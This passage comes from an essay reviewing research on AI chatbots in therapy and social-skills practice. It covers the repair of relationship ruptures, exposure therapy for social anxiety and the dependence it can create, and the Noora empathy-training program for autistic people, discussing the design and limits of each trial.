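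Liljedahl and colleagues suspect that handing the difficult moments to an AI would remove some of this work, since therapist and patient build their bond partly by getting through such moments. *Beyond the black box*, an essay in defense of psychodynamic therapy, describes Rebecca, who came to therapy after her fourth failed relationship, copied her therapist's appearance and speech, and sent a stream of gifts and emails. The therapist began to withdraw. Things improved when the therapist talked about Rebecca's clinging and this withdrawal as a problem they shared, and Rebecca gradually came to see the therapist as close to her but separate.

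The essay argues that an AI could never have done this, but that is a prediction from one case. A well-designed chatbot might well point out that someone is writing to it forty times a day, but it couldn't truthfully have told Rebecca that it had felt smothered and backed away, and she needed to learn that people react that way.

Chatbots do cause ruptures of a kind. One participant in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues felt worse because ChatGPT kept forgetting what they had told it, and 81% of participants had received generic or repetitive replies. Repairing these ruptures takes unusually little effort from the user. A typical chatbot apologizes as soon as the user complains, whether or not it did anything wrong, and it never needs an apology in return. The user therefore gets little practice at apologizing, which is harder than receiving an apology.

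The couples in the study by Molyneux and colleagues practiced taking each other's feelings into account. Sarah said she needs her partner David to tell her when something she said has hurt him, because that is how she realizes she has gone too far. Lisa and her partner have a rule that they must apologize or make up after an argument so that it doesn't run into the next day. In five of the six couples, the partners expected each other to make an equal effort. A chatbot can play the hurt sister in a rehearsal, but it has no hurt feelings of its own for Mara to consider.

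The best reply to this objection, which comes from the same interviews, is that nobody can learn to apologize while panicking. Tina said that when she has a problem with something, her partner Sean calms her down before they talk about it. Dylan thought it helped Josie that he didn't get upset whenever she did. Molyneux and colleagues suggest that this steadiness helped the women to speak openly.

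An AI might be able to provide the first stage while the partner is asleep. Another of Gundle's patients, whose diagnosis she doesn't give, consults a chatbot after every disagreement with a friend and says it helps her "not move too quickly and destroy things". *Can't help falling in love… with a bot*, a study of YouTube discussions about AI intimacy, reports that an AI companion's reliability can feel restorative to people who have been neglected.

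But the men, unlike a chatbot, were free to leave. Sean did leave for a few weeks, after years of worsening crises had overwhelmed him, and then came back. Josie used to keep Dylan near her at all times because she assumed he would eventually leave, but she relaxed as she noticed, to her surprise, that he was staying. She could learn something about whether people stay from Dylan, but not from a chatbot, because he had a choice.

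Six couples are a small and favorable sample. Molyneux and colleagues selected them because both partners rated the relationship as at least moderately satisfying, so the study leaves out couples who broke up even though the man was equally patient. The participants also reported using DBT skills in their conflicts, which may explain their satisfaction as much as the men's patience does. It is encouraging, though, that none of the twelve partners had a secure attachment style on the questionnaire, and that Sean, whose instinct had been to yell back, learned not to.

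An AI's calm is most likely to help if it is a short first stage, after which the patient goes back to the person she quarreled with. Chatbots may be able to encourage this. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people whose chatbots more often suggested turning to a friend, relative or peer were more likely to have contacted someone they trusted, and the odds doubled with each step up the frequency scale. Suggestions to seek professional help showed no such link. But the causation could run the other way, since people who have friends to call may be more likely to be told to call them.

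A trial could test whether a chatbot that helps patients plan how to talk to someone after a quarrel leads to more apologies than one that only soothes them. Two groups of patients in dialectical behavior therapy (DBT) would use the same chatbot between sessions, but only one group's version would go on to help with planning after soothing them. The researchers would have to ask friends and partners, as well as the patients, how many quarrels had ended in an apology.

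## Social anxiety: treatment by chatbot and avoidance through it

Lisa, who kept asking her partner whether he still loved her, feared losing someone she already had. People with social anxiety disorder are often afraid before a conversation starts, because they expect to seem awkward or stupid. *Anna vs. Judith* (Hlynsson, Mechler and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10.7% of people have the disorder at some point in their lives.

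A chatbot lets people with social anxiety have a conversation without the fear they feel around others. The theory behind the standard treatment gives some reason to doubt that these conversations also make them less afraid of people.

### How facing a fear reduces it

That treatment is exposure therapy, in which people repeatedly face what they fear in safe conditions, usually starting with something manageable. *Controlling Social Stress in Virtual Reality Environments* (Hartanto, Kampmann and colleagues, 2014) gives examples from therapy manuals. A patient might ask several strangers for directions to an obvious place, or rent a DVD and immediately ask for the money back because they don't own a player.

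On one influential account, patients learn most from such exercises when the result contradicts a strong prediction. Suppose Elias has just started a job and thinks there is an 80% chance that a colleague will brush him off if he suggests lunch. He asks, and she says she'd love to. If each friendly reply removes 30% of his fear, his estimate falls to 56%. He asks someone else, gets another friendly reply, and it falls to 39%. The numbers are invented, but the calculation follows the Rescorla–Wagner model, a formula from research on animal learning:

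new expectation = old expectation + 0.3 × (outcome − old expectation)

A rejection counts as 100 and a friendly reply as 0. The first friendly reply lowers Elias's expectation of rejection by 24 points, and the second lowers it by only 17 because it surprises him less.

If a third colleague turns him down, the same formula puts him back at 57%. Real people sometimes say no, so therapists also work on what patients think would happen after a refusal. Elias may believe the whole office would hear about it and think less of him. If someone refuses and the afternoon goes on as usual, he learns that a refusal is bearable, which he couldn't have learned from friendly replies. The DVD exercise seems designed to teach this, since the shop assistant may well be annoyed.

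Safety behaviors, which bring relief but interfere with learning, can block most of this. Elias might have a chatbot write his invitation and, when his colleague accepts, credit the wording. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, the expectations attached to each part of a situation add up. Suppose asking carries 80 points of expected rejection, and Elias believes the chatbot's wording takes away 60. He then expects a 20% chance of rejection, so a yes hardly surprises him. With a learning rate of 30%, his fear of asking falls by 30% of 20, or 6 points, from 80 to 74. Without the chatbot, it would have fallen to 56. His faith in the wording also rises by 6 points, from 60 to 66, so he relies on the chatbot a little more.

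This help may still be worthwhile at the start. If Elias would otherwise never ask anyone, 6 points are better than none, and he must now speak for himself at the lunch. It becomes a problem if he never writes an invitation without the chatbot.

### What a kind chatbot can teach

Elias could also practice on the chatbot instead of his colleagues. On this account, he would learn very little from it, because the reliability that makes it comfortable also means he already expects it to be friendly. If he puts the chance of rejection at 5%, a kind reply lowers it only to 3.5%.

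What Elias does learn may apply only to chatbots. Fear that has faded in one setting can return in another, which psychologists call renewal. The formula doesn't account for this because it treats fear as a single number that good experiences reduce. A newer theory, inhibitory learning, explains renewal by proposing that the old expectation remains and exposure adds a competing one. Elias would then hold both "people will laugh at me" and "they usually don't", and the setting would influence which one comes to mind, so what he learned in bed with his phone may not occur to him in the canteen.

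Bergsnev and Sánchez Laws (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) for virtual reality exposure therapy (VRET)*, draw on this theory to recommend varying the situations, the settings and the intervals between exercises, so that what patients learn isn't tied to a few cues. So Elias should ask different people in different places, including some who are in a hurry. A chatbot that replies in the same warm tone every evening offers very little variety, and that predictability may comfort people but make the chatbot bad for exposure.

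This is a prediction from theory, and it doesn't rule out that skills practiced with a chatbot carry over to conversations with people. A chatbot could correct what Elias plans to say and encourage him to say it to someone. But his fear of people would then shrink mainly because of what happened when he said it.

### Four weeks with an AI therapist

Hlynsson, Mechler and colleagues tested two AI therapists on 102 Swedish adults with social anxiety. They randomly assigned a third of the participants to cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), a third to psychodynamic therapy and a third to a waitlist. Both therapists ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, and a separate AI agent checked each reply against the treatment plan before the user saw it. Users could send up to 75 messages a day, at any hour.

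The CBT version explained how anxiety works, helped people question anxious thoughts and included exposure exercises. The psychodynamic version was based on the idea that feelings people aren't aware of can trigger anxiety, and that their ways of warding off those feelings make it worse. It helped people notice those feelings and the patterns they repeated with others.

The main outcome was the score on the Social Phobia Inventory, a 17-item questionnaire on fear, avoidance and symptoms such as blushing. Scores range from 0 to 68. The table gives the average scores of those who answered each time.

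| Group | Before | After four weeks | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBT from an AI | 41.4 | 31.9 | 27.6 |
| Psychodynamic therapy from an AI | 39.2 | 31.1 | 28.1 |
| Waitlist | 41.4 | 35.7 | 36.7 |

Both AI groups improved considerably, but so did the waitlist, and after four weeks neither AI group was significantly better off than the waitlist. In the main analysis, which allows for missing answers, the psychodynamic group scored 5.3 points below the waitlist (d = 0.43), with a margin of error from 12.7 points below to 2.2 points above. The CBT group scored 2.2 points below (d = 0.18).

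A month later, both groups' leads over the waitlist had grown, to 7.9 points (d = 0.65) for the psychodynamic group and 6.2 points (d = 0.51) for the CBT group. Only the psychodynamic group's lead was statistically significant.

The two AI groups never differed significantly, so the results don't show that the psychodynamic version worked better. The psychodynamic group also started 2.3 points below the waitlist, and the comparison didn't subtract this head start. Subtracting it would have reduced the group's lead to about 5.6 points, slightly less than the CBT group's.

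The later result is also less reliable than the earlier one. The paper's methods section limits comparisons with the waitlist to the end of treatment, so the later comparison was an addition. By the time of that comparison, 20 of the 34 people in the psychodynamic group were still answering, compared with 31 of the 34 on the waitlist. If the people who stopped answering were those the app had disappointed, the result overstates the psychodynamic group's lead.

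It is unclear why the waitlist group improved. Hlynsson and colleagues suggest that weekly questionnaires made people notice what they were avoiding and sometimes face it. This is a guess, and the waitlist group in the team's next trial barely improved. Still, scores fell 5.7 points without any treatment, so improvement in any social anxiety study without a comparison group may not be due to the treatment.

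Participants liked that the AI was always there and didn't judge them. One found it easier to be themselves with it than with a person, whose expectations they would have tried to meet. This must have been a relief, but socially anxious people mainly need to get used to other people's judgment and expectations, and these conversations had neither.

The trial can't show whether the CBT users faced their fears outside the app. The app encrypted all messages on people's phones to protect privacy, so the researchers couldn't count how many messages anyone had sent or how many people had tried an exposure exercise. The CBT version may have failed to beat the waitlist at four weeks because exposure through a chatbot doesn't work, because few people did the exercises, or because 34 people per group were too few to detect a moderate benefit.

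Users who reported a diagnosis of ADHD or autism finished about 6.6 points worse than others who had started with similar scores. That comparison is based on 38 people and leaves out the waitlist, so these users might have done worse than the others even without the app.

### Nine weeks of exercises, with feedback from AI or a person

*AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) reports a larger trial that used AI in a more limited role. The treatment was a nine-week online course in which participants read about anxiety, tested their predictions and did exposure exercises in situations they feared. Most of them received written feedback on their homework about once a week.

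The researchers randomly assigned 263 adults to six groups. Two groups received feedback from an AI and two from a human therapist. In each pair, the researchers told one group the truth about the source of its feedback and told the other group the opposite. A fifth group took the course without feedback, and a sixth was on a waiting list. A licensed psychologist reviewed every AI message before it went out but never changed one, so participants read what the AI had written. The review was still a protection that ordinary chatbot users lack.

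The course worked well. People who took it finished 13.6 points below those on the waitlist on the same 68-point inventory, a large effect (d = 1.23). It made little difference whether AI or a human wrote the feedback. Those with AI feedback scored 1.2 points worse, with a margin of error from 3.6 points better to 5.9 worse.

The researchers had decided in advance to call the AI "non-inferior", or no worse than a person for practical purposes, if they could rule out a disadvantage of more than 3.3 points. They couldn't rule it out. They had planned for 480 participants but stopped early, so the trial had too little data to determine whether the AI was non-inferior.

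The group without feedback did just as well as the groups with it, averaging 24.4 at the end against 26.2. AI feedback may therefore match a therapist's only because neither makes a difference. But only 20 of the 44 people without feedback completed the final questionnaire, and they may have been the most determined, so feedback could still have a moderate benefit.

Before the course, 74% of applicants found it more credible with feedback from a human than from an AI. This doubt didn't seem to hurt those who then got AI feedback. It also didn't matter which source the researchers had named, although the deception only partly worked. At the end, people who had been promised human feedback rated its source 46.5 on average, on a scale from 0 (certainly an AI) to 100 (certainly a human).

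Exercises may help more than conversation, since the course had a large effect and the AI therapist trial found only small ones, but the two trials are hard to compare. The course ran for more than twice as long, the AI's CBT version also included exercises, and the two waitlist groups had very different results. Neither trial varied the amount of exposure. The larger trial does show that socially anxious people can improve a great deal without a partner who is available all night, since some participants received feedback at most once a week and others never did.

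### A month with Luda

Luda Lee is a Korean companion chatbot that plays a cheerful 22-year-old student and offers friendship instead of therapy. In *Therapeutic Potential of Social Chatbots in Alleviating Loneliness and Social Anxiety* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 176 students chatted with it for four weeks, ideally at least three times a week. Their average score on the Liebowitz Social Anxiety Scale, which runs from 0 to 144, fell from 25.3 to 23.2.

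The researchers call this reduction significant, and statistically it is, but it is only about 0.15 standard deviations. Because everyone in the study talked to Luda, there is no way to tell whether the chatbot caused it. The survey took place in September and October, and students may have felt less shy as they got to know their classmates. People also often give milder answers when they fill in a questionnaire again. People on the Swedish waitlist improved by about half a standard deviation over the same length of time without treatment.

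Most of the students weren't very anxious to begin with. Both Swedish trials required a score of at least 30 on the Liebowitz scale, which the average Luda user wouldn't have met. The small change in these students is therefore poor evidence about people whose anxiety keeps them from making a phone call.

The students' comments are more informative about consistency. They mentioned empathy most often (59 times), and 24 comments praised Luda's constant availability. But 54 complained that she forgot earlier conversations, and 17 that the facts she gave about herself kept changing. Luda was thus unpredictable in a way, but not one that would help with social anxiety, because coping with a forgetful friend is a different skill from coping with one who might not like you.

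### Treatments without the frightening part

Exposure is rare in chatbot therapy. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combined ten randomized trials with 1,301 participants. The chatbots reduced depression (d = 0.40) but had almost no effect on anxiety in the eight trials that measured it (d = 0.03, with a margin of error from −0.09 to 0.15).

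Only one of the ten chatbots included exposure, and it was for people with irritable bowel syndrome. The others mostly taught people to question gloomy thoughts, plan activities or relax. Yuan and colleagues suggest this may partly explain the difference, since planning more activities is an effective treatment for depression on its own, whereas anxiety often calls for exposure.

The explanation is plausible, but only one trial included exposure, which is too few to test it. None of the ten trials was about social anxiety, and eight of the chatbots chose their replies from prepared material, so a modern language model might do better. Kai, the chatbot in the Israeli student trial, isn't among the ten, but it reduced anxiety compared with a waitlist.

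Yuan and colleagues also suggest why developers leave exposure out. A therapist who sees a patient turn pale can make the exercise easier, but a chatbot receives only text or, at best, a voice. If it pushes too hard, the patient may get worse. This risk is real, but human therapists are cautious about exposure too. Bergsnev and Sánchez Laws cite an estimate that only 10–30% of therapies in practice use it, partly because therapists and patients fear it will do harm.

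Developers also have a commercial reason to avoid exposure, since users are less likely to enjoy an app that asks them to embarrass themselves in a shop than one that lets them talk. In the nine-week course, 47% of those who reported on side effects said they had felt more anxiety. Some of that anxiety is probably part of effective treatment for social anxiety.

### An artificial partner who is hard to please

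A chatbot doesn't have to be kind. Elias could ask one to play a busy, curt colleague. One objection is that he wouldn't be afraid because he would know it was a game.

The 2014 experiments by Hartanto and colleagues suggest otherwise. Sixteen students wore a headset to watch a wildlife film, go on a blind date and attend a job interview, with virtual characters as the date and the interviewer. Although the students knew that nobody was really interviewing them, they rated their anxiety at 4.6 out of 10 in the interview, compared with 3.7 on the date and 2.4 during the film. Their heart rates rose in the same order, from 77 beats per minute during the film to 82 on the date and 84 in the interview.

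In a second experiment, 24 people went through a virtual job interview while the researchers varied the interviewer's mix of negative and positive replies. When the interviewer was more negative, people reported more anxiety, had faster heart rates and gave shorter answers. Across eight versions of the dialogue, the balance of negative to positive replies correlated at .91 with average anxiety and at −.94 with average answer length. The correlations are this high partly because they compare averages, which hide differences between people.

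The participants were volunteers who received no treatment, so the experiments show only that an artificial partner can provoke social fear and control its intensity. Both are necessary for exposure therapy, but not sufficient. The control is useful because some manuals advise keeping a patient's anxiety between 5 and 7 out of 10, and a therapist can't adjust how much a real interviewer frowns.

Bergsnev and Sánchez Laws describe how AI could take this further. It could ask a patient exactly what they expect to happen, then arrange a safe situation that proves that expectation wrong. It could also vary the difficulty in ways the patient can't foresee, within fixed limits, while a therapist watches and can step in. For Elias, a virtual colleague whose purpose and limits stay the same might be delighted on Monday, distracted on Tuesday and unable to come on Wednesday.

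This is still a proposal, and none of the 23 studies in the review tested a deliberately difficult conversation partner. One tested nearly the opposite, a virtual therapist running on GPT-4 that smiled often to win the patient's trust. Another came closer to the theory. It used the Rescorla–Wagner formula to suggest the next virtual scene based on what patients had expected and what had happened. Its suggestions often resembled those of experienced therapists, but only three patients and two therapists took part.

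Ordinary virtual reality exposure has a longer record. Two trials found that it reduced social anxiety about as much as exposure to real situations did, according to the 2026 review *Virtual reality in treatment of psychological disorders*. But Emmelkamp, Meyerbröker and Morina (2020) point out in *Virtual Reality Therapy in Social Anxiety Disorder* that many such trials also taught patients to question their thoughts, so it is hard to tell how much the virtual people contributed.

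*The Use of Virtual Reality Interventions to Promote Positive Mental Health* describes a less encouraging trial, led by Isabel Kampmann, in which 60 patients had ten 90-minute sessions with virtual people, had the same amount of exposure in real life, or were put on a waitlist. Both treatments reduced symptoms, but real-life exposure reduced them more, and the difference remained three months later. Real-life exposure also did more to reduce the fear of other people's negative opinions, which is the core of the disorder. One would expect these results if some of what patients learn with virtual people doesn't carry over to real people.

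Making the feared scene more lifelike may add little to treatment. In *Virtual Reality Exposure‐Enhanced Cognitive Behavioral Therapy (CBT + VRE) vs. CBT*, a pilot trial with 51 adolescents, those who imagined the feared situations improved at least as much as those who faced them in a virtual reality headset (d = 1.90 vs. 1.31 from before to after treatment). With 17 in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

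There is little evidence on how difficult the partner should be. *Effectiveness of a Participatory and Interactive Virtual Reality Intervention* let 32 people with social anxiety disorder choose between easy, medium and hard versions of social situations, and several of their anxiety scores improved. But the study compared them with healthy volunteers instead of untreated patients, and people who pick the hard version are probably braver to begin with.

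### Who watched what people did

Almost all of this evidence comes from questionnaires. The two Swedish trials and the Luda study relied on participants' own ratings, as did the anxiety and depression measures in the ten trials that Yuan and colleagues combined. The adolescent pilot trial and the study with three difficulty levels also used questionnaires to measure their results.

Kampmann's trial is the main exception, because it also measured how long patients could keep speaking. Patients in both treatments spoke for longer afterwards than those on the waitlist. Hartanto and colleagues also timed people's answers, but the interviewer was virtual.

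The Swedish and Korean questionnaires both include questions about avoidance, so a person who has stopped going out should get a worse score. They are less likely to detect safety behaviors. If Elias now goes to lunch every week but lets a chatbot write each invitation, he can truthfully report that he avoids less and feels calmer.

To find out whether he has learned anything, someone would have to watch him invite a colleague with his phone switched off. None of the chatbot trials included a test like that, or asked friends and colleagues whether they had noticed a change. So there is no good evidence yet on whether socially anxious people who talk to a chatbot go on to talk more or less to other people.

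### Do socially anxious people become dependent?

Socially anxious people seem to rely on chatbots more than others. Shen, Liu and Yan (2026), in *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link*, surveyed 395 adult chatbot users in China and found a correlation of .62 between social anxiety and dependence on AI. This is a strong correlation for psychology, and means that the two share about 39% of their variation.

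The survey's "dependence" scale measures how much people rely on chatbots for information, emotional support and everyday decisions. Someone who asks a chatbot about everything from tax forms to recipes can score high without being harmed, and Shen and colleagues warn against reading a high score as addiction.

Like the first Stanford survey of Character.AI users, this one took place at a single point in time, so it can't separate cause from effect. Anxious people may turn to chatbots because a chatbot won't judge them. Heavy reliance may also keep people anxious, as in the example of Elias, whose fear of asking barely fell while his faith in the chatbot's wording grew. Low confidence in one's own decisions could also cause both the anxiety and the reliance.

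As in the Replika trial, some of the correlation may also come from a habit of giving high ratings, because participants rated everything on the same scale in one sitting. Shen and colleagues ran the standard checks for this problem and found no severe case of it, but they acknowledge that such checks can't rule it out.

The link between anxiety and dependence was a little weaker among people who felt well supported by friends and family. This fits the idea that people use chatbots to make up for missing support, but the difference was tiny. Accounting for it improved the prediction of dependence by less than one percentage point. Socially anxious people tended to rely on chatbots more even when they felt well supported, perhaps because supportive friends don't make it easier to call a stranger.

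Folk and Dunn's year-long study established an order of events for loneliness and feelings of connection, but not for social anxiety. An experiment would be even more informative. Researchers could give socially anxious people either a chatbot that writes their messages or one that only encourages them to write their own, and then take both away. If reliance makes people more anxious, the first group should find it harder than the second group to write to anyone afterwards.

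The best evidence so far that constant availability can be too much for some socially anxious people is anecdotal. One participant in the four-week Swedish trial asked for built-in limits on daily and weekly use because the app kept responding no matter what, which had become overwhelming.

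## Autistic teenagers and adults practicing empathetic replies

Noora, a practice program from Stanford University, trains autistic people in conversational skills such as asking questions and giving compliments. Each exchange ends after one reply, so the program can't overwhelm anyone with endless conversation. Its first studies tested only the part that teaches people to respond with empathy when someone shares good or bad news. Someone who describes a terrible day and gets "uh huh" may conclude that the listener doesn't care, even if the listener noticed that they were upset.

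### One statement, one reply

In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults*, Koegel, Ponder and colleagues describe an exercise in which Noora presents a prewritten statement, such as "My current job is too stressful", and reads it aloud. The user rates its tone as positive, neutral or negative and finds out whether the rating was right. The user then types or speaks a reply, which the language model GPT-4 grades as empathetic or not, with an explanation. A good reply sets off confetti on the screen. If the user answers "Well mine isn't", the feedback explains that this may sound uncaring and suggests expressing sympathy and asking whether the person is looking for a new job.

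The researchers checked all of the roughly 330 statements in advance and wrote the suggested replies. According to Stanford HAI's *An AI Social Coach Is Teaching Empathy to People with Autism* (2025), this kept the model from generating inappropriate statements. The model runs live only to grade a reply and explain the grade.

The developers designed Noora so that it couldn't become a friend. Users can't choose a topic or keep chatting. Koegel and colleagues cite a concern that autistic adults may trust chatbots a great deal and become more isolated as a result. In Dolan's *Stanford scientists' AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show* (2026), project leader Lynn Koegel says the tool has a "precise focus on very specific areas", ones that can interfere with relationships and work.

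*From chat to change*, a paper on conversational tools for autistic people, lists predictability and low social pressure among the recurring principles of such tools. Noora offers both, with a format that never changes and feedback that opens with a phrase like "almost there" even when a reply fails. But it shows confetti only when a reply meets the standard.

Noora applies that standard fairly well, though too strictly. Two people checked 300 of its grades and agreed with 85% of them. In the disagreements that Koegel and colleagues describe, Noora had failed a reply that the checkers accepted. For example, it failed "Sorry to hear that. Me too" for shifting attention to the person replying. Noora failed about half of the 300 replies. If nearly all its errors were of this kind, around three in ten of the replies it failed were acceptable.

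### From 17% to 51%

Koegel and colleagues tested Noora with 30 autistic people aged 11 to 35, with an average age of about 18. All could hold a 20-minute conversation, and none gave empathetic replies to more than 60% of the openings in a first test. Half used Noora for about four weeks, with a target of ten exercises a day, five days a week. The other half went on a waitlist.

The test was a 20-minute video call with an autism specialist, who mentioned at least three pieces of bad news, such as having woken up with a headache, and two of good news. In 28 of the 30 final calls, the specialist didn't know whether the participant had used Noora. The social anxiety trials with chatbots relied on questionnaires, whereas this test measured how participants behaved with another person.

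The share of the openings that received an empathetic reply rose from about 17% to 51% in the Noora group and from 29% to 31% in the waitlist group. In a call with five openings, a Noora user would go from about one empathetic reply to two or three. The paper's test statistic implies that a randomly chosen Noora user would have improved more than a randomly chosen person on the waitlist about 84% of the time. Two Noora users went from 20% to 100%, while about a third of the group improved only a little.

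The comparison is less fair than a fully randomized one. Because of a malfunction, the first ten people assigned to Noora also got statements that didn't call for empathy. The researchers replaced them with ten others, whom they matched with people in the control group, so two-thirds of the Noora group seem not to have been randomly assigned. That may be why the group started 12 points below the waitlist group. People with unusually low scores tend to do better the next time anyway, but the waitlist group also had low scores and gained less than three points, so this tendency probably explains only a small part of the Noora group's 34-point rise.

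Like other waitlist trials, this one can't show whether the AI mattered, because a parent reading the same statements aloud might have helped as much. Koegel and colleagues based Noora on their own earlier face-to-face training, which also improved empathetic replies, but they didn't compare the two.

In the test, the specialist's statements were new to the participants but had the same form as Noora's exercises. Each gave a clear piece of news that called for a sympathetic reply. Friends are often less clear, and may sigh and say they're fine. They may also need more than one reply.

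It is also unclear what participants learned. Those who used Noora judged the tone of its statements correctly 93% of the time, so they could usually tell good news from bad, at least when they didn't also have to read a face. One of the two who reached 100% had given empathetic replies to 88% of Noora's first 50 statements, but to only 20% of the openings in the first call. This person could already produce a kind reply when prompted, and probably improved by getting into the habit of offering one unprompted in conversation.

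The trial is still the most direct evidence of skill transfer, since participants practiced with a machine and then did better with a person. It is unknown whether their relationships changed, because Koegel and colleagues didn't measure friendships or employment, which they call an important area for future research. They also held the last call at the end of the four weeks, so the trial can't show whether the habit lasted. Eleven of the 15 Noora users said they could use the skills regularly. Changes in confidence were mixed. The number who felt "very confident" responding to other people's good or bad fortune rose from two to four among Noora users and stayed at one on the waitlist.

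### Three interns at a hospital

In a later study, according to Dolan, three autistic hospital interns aged 19 to 22 used Noora before or after their shifts three days a week. During the workday, job coaches mentioned mistakes of their own or said they felt overwhelmed, and recorded how the interns responded.

The researchers had the three interns start at different times instead of using a control group. If each intern improves soon after starting, and not before, the cause is less likely to be something that affected all three at once, such as a change in how the coaches talked to them.

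The first intern responded with empathy about half the time before practicing, then scored between 75% and 100%. The second averaged 29% at first, then scored consistently high. The third had mostly given brief, literal replies. He improved markedly once he could speak to Noora instead of typing, and he eventually reached 90%, but it's hard to tell how much of this came from the practice rather than the switch to speech.

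The coaches made these remarks during ordinary shifts, so this was a more realistic test than a scheduled video call. However, the coaches also recorded the replies, and they probably knew who had started the training. Three interns are too few to show how often the training works, and the study didn't follow them into jobs.

### Practice with and without feedback

Noora combines repetition, grades, explanations and model answers, and neither study tests them separately. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2025) separated practice from feedback in a trial with 94 people in the United States and Britain. The participants had some background in fields such as psychology or social work but less than a year of counseling experience.

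Everyone chatted by text with three patients simulated by GPT-4o. The first and last chats were ten-minute tests. Between them, trainees practiced for 20 minutes, and a randomly chosen half could also read AI feedback on each message they had sent. Like Noora's, this feedback explained what was good or lacking and suggested an alternative.

The table shows how the trainees' messages changed between the first and last chats, in percentage points.

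| Share of messages with | Practice alone | Practice with feedback | Did the groups differ significantly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 | +5.4 | Yes |
| Good reflections of what the patient had said | +1.4 | +3.7 | No |
| Good questions | +2.4 | +6.6 | No |
| Poor suggestions | −5.9 | −5.5 | No |

Trainees who practiced without feedback became less empathetic (d = −0.52). Those who received feedback improved slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. The difference between the groups was fairly large (d = 0.72). The feedback group also got better at reflections and questions, but not clearly more than the group without feedback.

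Louie and colleagues attribute the pattern to the simulated patients' behavior. The patients were instructed to resist advice, so trainees in both groups learned to give bad advice less often. But the patients reacted no differently to an empathetic message than to a cold one. Trainees who had only these reactions to learn from saw no sign that empathy mattered, and gradually dropped it. The last patient was also less forthcoming about feelings, which may have contributed to the decline, but this can't explain the gap between the groups because both met that patient.

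If an AI companion is equally warm whether its user has been considerate or rude, the user can't learn from its reactions which works better with people. A useful practice partner needs consistent standards, which means responding differently to different behavior.

The trainees without feedback didn't notice that their empathy was declining, and their confidence in skills such as listening and reflecting feelings went up (d = 0.44). If researchers had relied only on the trainees' self-reports, they would have concluded that practice alone worked.

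Louie and colleagues' measure of empathy has a weakness. They trained the software that scored the messages largely on the same expert-labeled conversations they had used to train the feedback model, so trainees who received feedback were learning roughly the definition of empathy that the test applied. The session also took only 75 minutes, and every patient was simulated, so the trial doesn't show that the trainees became better at helping people.

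It also doesn't show what makes Noora work. The counseling trainees had to learn what a good reply looks like, and they could learn that from feedback. The Noora user who got 88% right at the start had few mistakes to correct, so may have benefited more from repetition than from feedback. Researchers could test this by having everyone practice with Noora's statements but giving feedback to only half of the participants.

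Feedback can also discourage people. One trainee, who received corrections on six of seven messages, said it "feels like nothing's ever going to be right for this AI". Noora's strict grading could discourage someone who already expects to get conversations wrong, although none of the 15 users in the trial reported disliking the program.

### Who should adapt to whom?

Many autistic people object to the idea behind this kind of training. When an autistic and a non-autistic person misunderstand each other, each has failed to read the other, yet the autistic person is usually the one who gets the training. Damian Milton named this mutual failure the "double empathy problem" in 2012.

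Autism Answers Back's *Noora*, a blog post about the trial, argues that a program that defines empathy in only one way and drills people until they produce it is "teaching mimicry". The post points out that Koegel and colleagues didn't measure whether conversations felt better to the autistic participants, whether their partners understood them better, or whether they became less lonely. It proposes a version of Noora that uses model answers by autistic writers and also trains non-autistic people to recognize autistic forms of empathy.

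Koegel and colleagues anticipate this objection. They accept that many autistic people are comfortable with how they communicate and would prefer accommodation to training, but say that others want to change. Of 53 people they asked, 51 said they wanted to improve their social skills. The researchers included only people who had substantial difficulty with empathetic replies. Before the trial, twenty autistic people tried Noora and suggested changes, including the confetti. Noora accepts many replies as correct.

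This is a good answer, at least for the adults, to the charge that Noora forces change on people who don't want it. We can't infer much about autistic people in general from the figure of 51 out of 53, because it comes from people who had responded to recruitment for a study of social communication. It's also hard to know how much of the youngest participants' wish came from their parents.

The claim that Noora accepts many kinds of reply is weaker. Noora rejected "Sorry to hear that. Me too", although the two checkers thought the reply was fine and the counseling framework Louie and colleagues used counts sharing a relatable experience as a way to show empathy. In this case, Noora taught a narrower norm than many non-autistic people follow.

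The participants' success at judging tone also fits the critics' view better than Stanford HAI's headline about "teaching empathy". People who can tell that a statement is sad but don't say anything sympathetic may care and show it differently, or may not know that the other person expects a remark. Learning the expected remark can still help, as learning a local greeting helps someone who moves abroad. But it addresses only one side of a mutual misunderstanding, and a hospital could also teach its other staff that a brief reply needn't mean indifference.

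### Autistic adults and ordinary chatbots

Most autistic people who use AI for social advice use general chatbots rather than Noora, and these will discuss anything and write the reply for them. In *It's the only thing I can trust* (2024), a study of advice about communication at work, autistic workers preferred a chatbot to a human adviser, but professional practitioners worried that its advice could mislead the workers and that it often assumed a non-autistic point of view.

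*I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 3,984 posts from Reddit, X and Tumblr that discussed ChatGPT and autism, focusing on first-person accounts by people who described themselves as autistic. Some valued being able to ask ChatGPT the same anxious question repeatedly without wearing out the people they loved. One told ChatGPT that they were overwhelmed at a public pool and needed help, and reported that it worked. Others were relieved that they didn't have to mask, which means suppressing autistic traits to fit in, because a blunt reply wouldn't offend a chatbot.

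Many also pasted confusing messages into ChatGPT to find out what the sender meant, or had it turn an angry draft into a polite email to a colleague. One writer eventually couldn't send an email without ChatGPT and felt that algorithms were "interacting with people through me", which they called "the ultimate masking". Elias, the new employee with social anxiety, could become similarly dependent if a chatbot wrote all his invitations.

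Noora users have to write their own reply before they see a better one, and that order may matter. A chatbot that rewrites every email removes that attempt, and with it much of the chance to learn. Louie and colleagues cite research in which suggestions offered during a task made learners dependent, and sometimes left them worse off once the help ended. But not everyone who uses a chatbot this way wants to learn to write the emails themselves. Someone exhausted by office politeness may reasonably prefer to spend the effort on friends.

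Ma and colleagues also found complaints that ChatGPT agrees too readily, which is dangerous when someone uses it to diagnose themselves. Their codebook lists 239 types of benefit and 50 types of risk, but these are counts of themes rather than people, so they don't show that benefits are more common. The researchers couldn't verify that the writers were autistic, and autistic people who don't write fluently are missing from this kind of data.

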